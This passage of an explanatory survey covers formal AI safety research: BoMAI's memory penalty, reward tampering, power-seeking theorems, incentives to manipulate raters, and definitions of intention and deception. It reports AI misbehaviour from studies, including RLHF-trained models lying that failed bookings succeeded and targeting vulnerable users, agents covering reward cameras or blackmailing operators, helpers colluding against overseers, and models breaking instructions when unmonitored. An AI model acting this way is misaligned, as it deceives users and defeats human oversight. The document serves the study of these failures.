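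Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that a causal influence diagram with "nice" properties does not immediately show that the agent will behave "nicely". This applies to every design whose safety depends on the diagram lacking a certain path. Holtman's planning agent avoids the problem because its designer draws the diagram that the agent plans with. BoMAI learns its own model, so its designers can only influence which models it favours.

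### A charge for memory

BoMAI's world-models are computer programs that read its actions and output observations and rewards. The designers cannot inspect each program to see what it treats as the reward, because there are infinitely many programs and most contain nothing a person would recognise as a room or an operator. Instead, the designers restrict how much memory a program can use.

Each program alternates between two phases. Between episodes it has unlimited working memory but cannot print anything. During an episode it must print observations and rewards using only $\ell$ cells of memory. BoMAI's initial probability for a program is proportional to

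$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

with another factor that depends on the program itself. If $\beta = 0.1$, a program that needs three more cells than another starts with a thousandth of its weight, other things being equal. Making $\beta$ smaller makes the penalty harsher.

Because the room is sealed, an accurate program can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards, when memory use isn't penalized. A program that models the reward as the final content of the memory cell has to output the reward during the episode, so it must first compute what the operator will do after leaving and how that will affect the computer. This takes extra memory, and the penalty makes the program less probable.

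### Benign models and the theorem

To prove that the penalty works, Cohen and colleagues must define which models are safe. Nothing in the world can cause a program's output in the relevant sense, because that output is not an event in the world, so they link each model to a real-world *feature*. A feature is a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the world, such as the number the operator has just typed. A model models a feature $F$ if, for every sequence of actions, the rewards it outputs have the same distribution as $F$ would have in reality. Maximising reward in the model is then the same as maximising $F$ in the world.

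A model is *benign* if it models a feature whose value in episode $i$ does not depend on outside events that the actions in that episode cause. The operator's typed reward meets this condition, but the final content of the memory cell does not. A model that corresponds to no feature is also not benign.

The proof rests on the *Space Requirements Assumption*. Let $\mu$ be a perfectly accurate world-model. The assumption is that, with probability 1, any model that is not benign but predicts the results of BoMAI's actual behaviour to within some small error $\varepsilon$ needs more memory during episodes than $\mu$. With $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ for the model BoMAI uses in episode $i$, the theorem is

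$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\exists i_0 \; \forall i > i_0 : \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1.$$

If the designers make the penalty harsh enough, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models can be as close to 1 as they like.

The argument combines three facts:

- BoMAI's most probable model eventually predicts the results of its actual behaviour to within $\varepsilon$.
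- With a harsh enough penalty, its most probable model will probably, from some point on, use no more memory than $\mu$.
- By assumption, any model this accurate that is not benign uses more memory than $\mu$.

So a model that is not benign would eventually be either too inaccurate or too large. The second fact comes from treating all the larger models as a single alternative to $\mu$. If BoMAI's initial beliefs favour $\mu$ over that alternative by more than 1,000 to 1, the probability that the alternative keeps overtaking $\mu$ for ever is below one in a thousand.

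### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem gives no bound on $i_0$, the episode after which BoMAI is safe. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door early ends its rewards, and a human mentor could demonstrate this. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible, but it covers only plans in which the door opens early, so it doesn't cover the memory-cell trick, which works after an episode that ends normally.

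A harsher penalty may also prolong the risky period. The true model probably needs a lot of memory, so lowering $\beta$ lowers its initial weight too. Suppose a crude model needs 60 cells and the true one 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, the evidence must favour the true model by a factor of $10^{40}$ to make up for the memory penalty alone.

The effect is visible in another of their results. BoMAI sometimes hands a whole episode to the mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the expected sum of the squares of its probabilities of handing over is at most

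$$\frac{\eta \, \text{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a constant that sets how readily BoMAI asks for help, $\text{Ent}(w)$ measures its initial uncertainty, and $w(\pi^h)$ and $w(\mu)$ are its initial probabilities for the mentor's true policy and the true environment. The bound grows as $w(\mu)$ shrinks, so the parameter that makes eventual safety more certain also weakens the guarantee about how soon BoMAI can stop relying on its mentor.

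Nobody could run the algorithm, because it has to consider every computable model of the world, including one that simulates the world accurately. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, the exhaustive game-playing method that came before practical chess programs. Any practical version would have to use approximations, and someone would have to show that these preserve the preference for benign models.

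Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. They looked at agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard for the OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple simulated tasks, and took the agent with the smallest neural network for each of ten tasks. Networks tended to be wider for tasks with more variables. The smallest network for a task with 2 variables had layers up to 20 units wide, compared with 400 for a walking robot with 24 variables. But the width rose to 1,600 for a harder course with the same robot and the same 24 variables, so the number of variables explains only part of the difference. Several of the agents used methods such as DQN and A3C, whose networks choose actions or estimate their value and do not model the environment. Cohen and colleagues found no data on whether modelling a room and its surroundings takes more memory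 than modelling the room alone, which is the question the assumption concerns.

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt it. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about the design, Cohen awarded cash prizes for objections. David Krueger won one for suggesting that a model might reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. An accurate model of the room has to predict what the operator types, which may mean simulating much of what the operator thinks, including thoughts about the outside world. Predicting the outside world might then take little extra memory. The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about simulated aliens. A short program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants deliberately predict BoMAI's observations accurately, and this program could become BoMAI's preferred model even though those inhabitants have aims of their own.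 Krueger's objection seems more damaging because it only requires an operator who thinks about life outside the room.

### Deception inside the room

An unambitious agent can still be dishonest. If the operator asks for the solution to a problem, BoMAI earns reward for a solution that convinces the operator, and being correct helps it earn that reward only if the operator can recognise a correct solution. Paul Christiano won a prize for making the same point.

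Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people can learn from it. After discovering that an earlier answer was wrong, a team of operators could ask for a new proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next, and become better judges by doing so. This works for answers that people can eventually check. A false answer that nobody catches may cause harm outside the room, which BoMAI has no incentive to prevent under the diagram.

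They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. It can act outside only through the operator, so the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That reply is reasonable if the operator recognises the threat and knows which actions would carry it out. But BoMAI might base its threat on something the operator already intended to do, and defeating the threat could then mean giving up that plan.

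The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), adds two designs meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents in the same room debate a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. This gives each agent a reason to expose the other's mistakes but no reason to seize control of the contest from outside.

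The other design replaces rewards with a score for making the agent's operator better at forecasting. At the end of an episode, the operator states a probability $p$ that some event will happen. The agent's score is $\log p$ if it happens and $\log(1-p)$ if it does not. If the event happens, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from about −0.69 to −0.11. To keep the agent from rigging the events, the designers make it predict the record of outcomes as if its actions had no effect on them. Like Holtman's planner, the agent is safe partly because it acts on a belief that its designers know may be false. The design still needs the room, because without it the agent could raise its score by seizing power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

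The journal version also closes a loophole in the memory penalty. A program can store information in its internal states as well as on its tape, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one memory cell. The revised penalty therefore applies to $\ell + \log_2 S$, where $S$ is the number of states.

### Messages and what they refer to

The memory-cell problem is an instance of a wider problem. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses this wider problem for an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. When people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world pleases them, the agent has to work out what pleased them. It may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

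In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The box removes the difficulty of measuring what people want, but the agent can still explain its rewards in two ways, as following the number on the box or as following the number the camera reports. An agent that acts on the second explanation can get more reward by putting a picture of a 1 in front of the camera.

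The paper discusses five ways to avoid this outcome and the concerns each raises. One is myopia, the idea behind BoMAI. Short-horizon training of language models applies the same idea to present systems. The other four are imitating people, avoiding risks, inferring goals from behaviour, and quantilization, which means picking at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of taking the best one.

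In an article for general readers carried by The Decoder, they argued much more bluntly that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a capable enough agent of this kind. For a covered camera to lead to that outcome, the agent must also count rewards far into the future, expect people to interfere, and be able to overpower them. One can accept that the agent would tamper and still doubt one of these conditions.

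Other critics, such as the hosts of Hear This Idea, dispute the starting assumption, suggesting that trained models may not automatically pursue reward and that reward may not be the main target of advanced agents in practice. This objection also applies to BoMAI. Its theorem concerns an algorithm that explicitly maximises the rewards of one episode, but a network trained in a sealed room on short episodes might learn a longer-term aim that happened to earn good rewards there.

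### Power as a range of options

Alexander Turner and colleagues approach ambition from the opposite direction in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Instead of designing an agent that has no use for power, they define power for any MDP and work out how often optimal agents seek it. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ the most discounted reward an agent can expect from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. Then

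$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

This averages how well an agent could do from $s$ over many possible goals. The formula leaves out the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can no longer change, and the fraction in front converts the total to an average per step.

Suppose an agent must choose between a door to a single room and a door to a hall with three rooms, and will stay forever in the room it picks. The reward for each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The single room has a POWER of 1/2. If we ignore the short delay in crossing the hall, the hall has a POWER of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three such numbers. The best of the four rooms is behind the hall door three times out of four, so for most goals the agent does better by choosing the door that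 leads to more POWER.

The general theorems do not require rewards to be independent. Roughly, they apply when one action leaves open a copy of every option that another leaves open, and perhaps more. Any distribution over reward functions can be turned into a set of variants by shuffling which states receive which rewards. The first action is more likely than the second to be optimal in at least as many of these variants as it is less likely.

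An appendix shows that this is not simply true by definition. It gives a case in which the action that leads to more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, need not be the one more likely to be optimal, because the route to more options can be longer. Suppose going north leads to a junction from which the agent can reach three rooms, one nearby and two further on, while going north-east leads directly to the two further rooms. If only the rooms carry reward and the agent prefers to get it slightly sooner, north is the better choice only when the nearby room is the best of the three, which happens about a third of the time.

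*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to agents that are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. In the example of the single room and the hall, an agent whose average reward is up to 0.1 below optimal still averages at least 0.65 from the hall, compared with at most 0.5 from the room.

BoMAI is consistent with these theorems. Suppose an agent could end up in any of ten final states, two inside the room and eight outside, and only one of them carries a reward. Shuffling the reward among the states puts it outside in eight cases out of ten, and the agent then has to leave the room to get it. BoMAI's designers choose one of the other two cases by ending the episode before anything outside can affect the reward. A world-model that is not benign undoes this choice because it makes BoMAI's reward depend on outside events again.

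The diagram gives a definite answer about one known objective, whatever numbers are filled in. It also distinguishes power inside the task from power outside it, which POWER does not. A chess program that keeps its pieces mobile increases its POWER without being ambitious. But a path through the outside world shows only that an agent may have a reason to act there, not how many goals would give it one. The theorems count those goals, but only for a fixed reward function on the states of a known environment, so they leave out the memory cell and the learned world-model. Using the count as a forecast also requires assuming that training picks goals in roughly the way the shuffling does, which is the assumption Thorstad attacked in the theorem about shutdown.

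Neither formalisation includes the people who would lose power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes the underlying fear as one of agents permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity, but an agent can raise its POWER by learning a language or saving money, at nobody's expense. BoMAI's definition is too strict, since an agent with a reason to plant a single tree outside the room would fail it.

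## Influence on people, and how intention differs from incentive

BoMAI gains nothing from what happens outside its room, but it can gain by influencing the operator, who types its rewards. So can any system that learns from human ratings. People have to see what the system did before they can rate it, so its behaviour affects their beliefs and mood, and these affect the rating. The diagram therefore contains the path

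$$\text{behaviour} \to \text{person's beliefs, mood and preferences} \to \text{rating}.$$

Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that a single interaction is enough to create an incentive to influence people. We usually read a post before deciding whether to like it, and a post that stirs our emotions may get more likes. A credible-sounding summary may get a good rating even if it misses the main points. BoMAI's short horizon keeps it unambitious but doesn't remove this path from the agent's behaviour through the rater to the rating. Designers can't just remove the path either, because a rating that didn't depend on what the rater saw would contain no information about the behaviour.

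Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings of this kind. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and initially behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. In each round, the experimenters trained the model towards well-rated replies and away from badly rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, violence and theft in users who wanted encouragement. Users could not see errors from its booking tool, so when the tool failed, the model told them that their booking had succeeded.

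In one version, only 2% of the simulated therapy users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The users were simulated, and the experimenters chose scenarios where they expected trouble, so the results don't show how often this happens in real products. They do show that training can use random variation in a model's replies to find the path.

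### Helpers for the overseer

One proposed remedy, called scalable oversight, gives the person a helper system that examines the behaviour and advises on the rating. The helper might point out that a summary leaves something out, or warn of an attempt at manipulation. In the diagram, this adds the path

$$\text{behaviour} \to \text{helper's advice} \to \text{person's beliefs} \to \text{rating},$$

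but the original path remains. As Ward and colleagues note, the learning system may still gain by deceiving the person, and now it may also gain by deceiving the helper. They also question whether a weaker helper can supervise a more capable system. Another danger is collusion, because the two systems might both do better by misleading the person together.

The same applies to tools that let the overseer inspect a system's internal workings. If training shapes those workings in response to the ratings, it can favour ones that make the tool's output misleading.

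A good helper could still make deception a net loss for the model. Williams and colleagues tested a simple version, using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four filtering methods they tried was clearly best. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

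### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the path in the world and change what the agent optimises, so that effects along the path no longer count. They call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is

- subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it,
- manipulable, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm.

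A person's political beliefs are delicate, for example, because there may be no ethical way to rank them and designers may not trust themselves to describe the right ones. A market price can be delicate because the law forbids deliberately influencing it. The implemented reward function can be delicate too, since an agent that changes it may also remove the penalty for doing so.

Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that the side effects of actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. This argument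 is less convincing when one recommender supplies most of what a person reads.

### An objective that leaves out one path

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of an MDP into a robust part $S$ and a delicate part $Z$. Let $a$ be an action the agent is considering, $\bar a$ a default action, and $\pi$ the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. The effect of $a$ on total reward that does not run through $Z$ is

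$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, a,\, Z_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon) - \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \bar a}(\varepsilon).$$

The first term is the reward if the agent takes action $a$ but the delicate state develops as it would have after $\bar a$. This is a nested counterfactual, like the test performance of students who are taught in the lecture hall but attend as often as they would have online. The second term doesn't depend on $a$, so the agent can ignore it when comparing actions. An agent that maximises this quantity has a *path-specific objective*.

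To train such an agent, designers can proceed as follows:

1. Draw the causal graph and decide which variables are delicate.
2. Choose a default, such as the behaviour of a policy they trust.
3. Predict how the delicate variables would develop from the current state under that default. The prediction must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly.
4. Simulate the agent's possible actions with the delicate variables set to the predicted values, and add up the rewards.
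5. Train the agent towards the actions that score best, let it act in the real environment, and repeat from the state that results.

If designers can't simulate a trusted policy, they can use a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or hold it at its current value. Current-reward-function optimisation treats the reward function as the delicate state and holds it at its current value. The counterfactual design for learning rewards from people uses the trusted policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these earlier designs therefore also rely on stability, although the papers proposing them don't mention it.

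For this calculation, designers need the right graph and at least partial observations of the delicate state, which are difficult to get when that state is someone's beliefs. When the agent acts over more than one step, they must also estimate a quantity that no experiment can measure. The robust state $S_1$ affects later rewards both directly and through the delicate state. The formula uses the $S_1$ that follows $a$ for the direct route and the $S_1$ that follows $\bar a$ for the route through the delicate state, but the two never occur together. In a simulator, designers can run both versions with the same random numbers. Without one, they need extra assumptions, and their estimates may be wrong. But even a poor estimate removes the incentive to control $Z$, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action.

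### An ice cream and a simulated recommender

In the first test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10. A second agent has a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate and holds it at its current value. This agent plans as if the short path would stay blocked even after a push, so it takes the long path and earns 1.

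If the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short path. A version that acts at random a tenth of the time sometimes pushes the person by accident and then benefits, which raises its average reward to 1.43. The agent never pushes on purpose, but its objective would give it no reason to help the person out of the river.

The second test uses a content recommendation simulation that Krueger and colleagues built in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks pick articles and earn a point for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Each network learns to predict clicks. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst, which favours networks whose users have become more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not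 their loyalty to the service. When selecting networks, they scored each one as if users' preferences had followed the default.

The simulation ran 100 times, with 2,000 steps in each run. All three ways of predicting the delicate state reduced the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing loyalty, and they added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, which strengthens those interests whether or not it gains from the change. Removing the incentive did not make the simulated preferences safe, because they were not stable.

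### Not trying to influence people, and trying not to

Impact measures penalise the agent if people's preferences end up different from what they would have been under some baseline. Ward and colleagues contrast these measures, which "try not to influence", with path-specific objectives, which "don't try to influence". An agent with an impact penalty still has a reason to control preferences, because it gains by keeping them near the baseline.

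As an example with invented numbers, suppose a recommender can show a football fan three kinds of post. It receives a penalty of 0.5 for each unit of change in the fan's preferences.

| Post | Click rate | Click rate if preferences had not changed | Change in preferences | Click rate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More football | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A film about astronomy | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
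| Provocative rumours | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

A recommender rewarded for clicks shows the rumours. With the penalty, it shows more football and might also have a reason to keep the fan from finding new interests. With the path-specific objective, it shows the astronomy film because the fan would enjoy it even without the change in taste, although the film still changes the fan's preferences.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and in total, measured against a baseline policy. This allows some influence, but the incentive remains below the limits, so a system that gains from influence has a reason to shift preferences as far as the limits permit.

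Some systems are meant to influence people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. The program would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. Designers therefore have to decide which parts of a person are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that this is a complicated ethical choice.

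### What an agent intends

Farquhar and colleagues describe their agent as one that does not intend to affect the delicate state. An instrumental control incentive is weaker evidence about an agent than an intention. It describes what optimal policies gain in a given set-up, and a particular agent may not act for the sake of that gain. Carroll and colleagues note that a system with too little data or training may never act on an incentive.

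Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention using structural causal influence models. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative just as good for the agent. For a policy $\pi$, an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ and a single variable $O$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{O_\pi}].$$

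The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative when $O$ takes the value it would have had under the original policy. If $O$ is not guaranteed to take that value, the alternative must be worse.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If the payout is worth 10 to him and the garage 4, burning the garage is worth 6 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the payout were guaranteed either way, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and he would have no reason to burn it, so he intends to get the payout. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still burn the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

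Under this definition, the lecturer who goes online despite the empty seats also does not intend the low attendance, even though there is an instrumental control incentive on attendance. Going online is worth 85 with 50 students attending, while teaching in the hall would be worth only 65 if attendance were guaranteed to be 50.

The full definition adds refinements for more complicated cases:

- Several outcomes may together provide the reason for an action, when no single one would be enough. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee makes the alternative as good.
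- An agent intends an outcome only in the circumstances where its policy makes a difference. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the recommender doesn't intend the extra viewing.
- The model represents the agent's beliefs. A man who plans to kill his uncle, and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle, did not intend that death.

Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for intention is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive. We can therefore use a graph to rule out both, but not to determine which is present.

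An agent can also have an intention without a corresponding incentive. In another example, a recommender gets full reward either by matching each user's taste or by showing everyone addictive content. Suppose we add a variable for the craving that addictive content causes. An instrumental control incentive must hold under every optimal policy, and the matching policy is optimal without any craving, so there is no such incentive on craving. But a recommender that shows addictive content may still intend the craving, because showing everyone comedies would earn just as much reward if the craving were guaranteed.

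Other researchers define intention differently. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent only if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses Duff's legal definition, which does not mention planning. Under that definition, an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes its action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on a formal definition as an open problem.

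### Looking for intention in behaviour

An AI system's beliefs are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. They fix an outcome and check whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, they infer that it intended the outcome. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the agent adapts optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when doing so strictly increases its utility.

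The first example of the test is CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Other researchers had found that an agent trained on the standard levels kept running to the end even when they placed the coin directly in front of it. So getting the coin was not, by itself, enough of a reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it passed the test.

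Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user described a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model replied that they should call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told it to make the user say "banana". It gave hints and stopped once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

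The test can easily mislead, as a third case shows. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the added words made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, and the same could be true in the ambulance example.

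These examples come from a few conversations with an old model, and newer work uses more systematic tests, though not of this exact definition. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) places a language model agent in a grid world and changes the layout without changing the difficulty. The agent coped well with this, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. This supports the worry about GPT-4, because changing the prompt can alter behaviour without revealing the agent's reasons. The paper therefore also examines the model's internal activations.

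*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) examines whether models break instructions when doing so is more useful for certain goals. The researchers tested ten models on 1,680 samples, varying how useful the forbidden behaviour was, whether anyone was monitoring it and whether an honest route was available. Most of the models sometimes broke the instructions, but such cases were rare, and two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of them. Varying an action's usefulness addresses Ward and colleagues' question more closely than adding a sentence about an ambulance does.

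Williams and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its reply, so it is uncertain evidence of what the model intended. In their experiments, this reasoning often endorsed manipulating users, supposedly for their own good.

### Deception

Ward and others used intention to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent $S$ deceives an agent $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if

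- $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision,
- $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false,
- $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

The test for belief is also behavioural. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\phi$ is false.

One example is a war game. The signaller $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and the target $T$ sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for its preferred action, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

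| Signaller's policy | Points if strong | Points if weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Retreat when weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Retreat when weak, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The signaller intends to prevent the attack, because it would do better to retreat when weak if the target were certain not to attack. When the signaller is weak, the target falsely believes that it is strong. The signaller does not share this belief, because it would defend whatever it observed about its strength. All three conditions hold, so the signaller deceives the target.

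One of the two remedies Sahbane and colleagues tried is a path-specific objective that ignores the signaller's influence on the target. It makes the signaller honest in this game. But in another game, the signaller earns points only by affecting the target's bet on a number that only the signaller can see. The same objective leaves the signaller with nothing to learn in that game, because ignoring its influence on the target also rules out useful advice.

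The other remedy, *shielding*, tests each better-scoring policy for deception in every possible situation and accepts it only if it passes. This produced the best honest policy in both games. Shielding requires a safe starting policy, and checking every situation is practical only in very small games.

Other definitions rely less on intention. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same main title bases its definition on the study of signalling by animals. The assistant that lies about bookings fits Park and colleagues' definition, because it systematically creates false beliefs that earn good ratings. To apply the definition based on intention, we would have to ask whether the assistant would tell the truth if approval were guaranteed. A trained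 model might keep lying even then, out of something like habit. The test would then find no intention to win approval, even though training produced the lies because they won approval.

### Manipulation, and harm without intention

Manipulation is broader than deception, because people can also manipulate others with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of discouraging someone from boarding a plane by telling them about recent crashes. They find that definitions of manipulation draw on the concepts of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead emphasises that manipulation exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often covertly.

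Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence that people know about persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they do not. But it is unclear what people must be unaware of, since few users understand how a recommender works. It is also unclear whether manipulation must be harmful. Changing the default on organ donor forms, for example, influences people without their deliberation, and many would consider the result good.

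If the definition of manipulation includes intent, researchers need a way to measure it, and they don't agree on one. Without intent, the definition is too broad, because it would cover a system that tries a harmful action once while exploring. Carroll and colleagues don't resolve this problem, but argue for precautions in the meantime.

One objection to relying on intention is that a system can cause the same harm without it. A language model may imitate manipulative passages in its training text without gaining anything from the manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. A recommender with a path-specific objective would still show that content because it is interesting, and would radicalise the user without intending to.

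Path-specific objectives therefore protect people from an agent that would search for their weaknesses, but not from one whose ordinary work harms them. Preventing that harm requires measuring how people change and deciding which changes are bad. Comparing users with how they would have been without the system still leaves that decision, because they might have become more polarised anyway. Financial regulators also have to decide whether to require intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

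## Where the diagram comes from and whose beliefs it describes

Every graphical test in the previous sections starts from an existing diagram, but two careful people can draw the same system differently and reach opposite conclusions about what it has reason to do.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses a case based on a doubt Paul Christiano raised about incentive analysis. In actor-critic training, a common form of reinforcement learning, a program called the actor chooses an action $A$, which affects the state $S$ and so the reward $R$. Another program, the critic, produces a list $Q$ of the reward it predicts for each action. The actor is trained to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, so its utility is $Y = Q(A)$. The critic is trained to predict rewards accurately, so its utility is $W = -(R - Y)^2$.

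One modeller might treat the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as an ordinary chance event. The critic's decision then affects its utility only along the path

$$Q \to Y \to W.$$

The state and the reward are not on this path, so there is no instrumental control incentive on either. The modeller would conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world. Another modeller might treat the whole system as one agent that chooses $A$ to obtain $R$. The path is then $A \to S \to R$, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the state.

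Kenton and colleagues consider the first diagram a mistake and the second accurate but coarse. Their own, more detailed diagram has two agents, each with its own utility. The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers only diagrams with one agent, so it can't be applied to theirs.

The same choice arises when a diagram models a single agent over time. The TI-considering agent has a reason to control its future reward function because its diagram represents its later decisions as those of another agent.

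### Merging, splitting and leaving out

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues give two conditions for an accurate diagram. A directed path should lead from $X$ to $Y$ exactly when changing $X$ from outside could change $Y$. If two variables are still correlated given some others, those others must not d-separate them.

These conditions exclude many diagrams, but modellers can still merge nodes, split them or leave some out. In reward modelling, for example, a system learns a reward function from a user's feedback. The modeller can leave out the learned function, because the feedback determines it, but must include the user's preferences, because they are a common cause of all the feedback. Without them, the diagram would wrongly imply that one piece of feedback gives no information about the next.

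Reward modelling also resembles CIRL, since both use a person's behaviour to learn what the person wants. The CIRL diagram has an arrow directly from the person's preferences to the reward, whereas in reward modelling the preferences affect the reward only through feedback, which the agent's earlier actions can influence. A modeller who drew the CIRL diagram for a system with a trained reward model would therefore miss that the agent can raise its reward by influencing the feedback.

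Modellers also have to decide what to treat as an agent. In some versions of reward modelling, previously trained systems help people give feedback. Everitt and colleagues treat these helpers as part of the feedback process, because drawing them as agents complicated the diagram without adding much insight. That is reasonable for comparing designs, but a helper without a utility node has no incentives in the diagram, so the diagram cannot show any reason for the helper to collude with the system it is checking.

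### An experiment for finding agents

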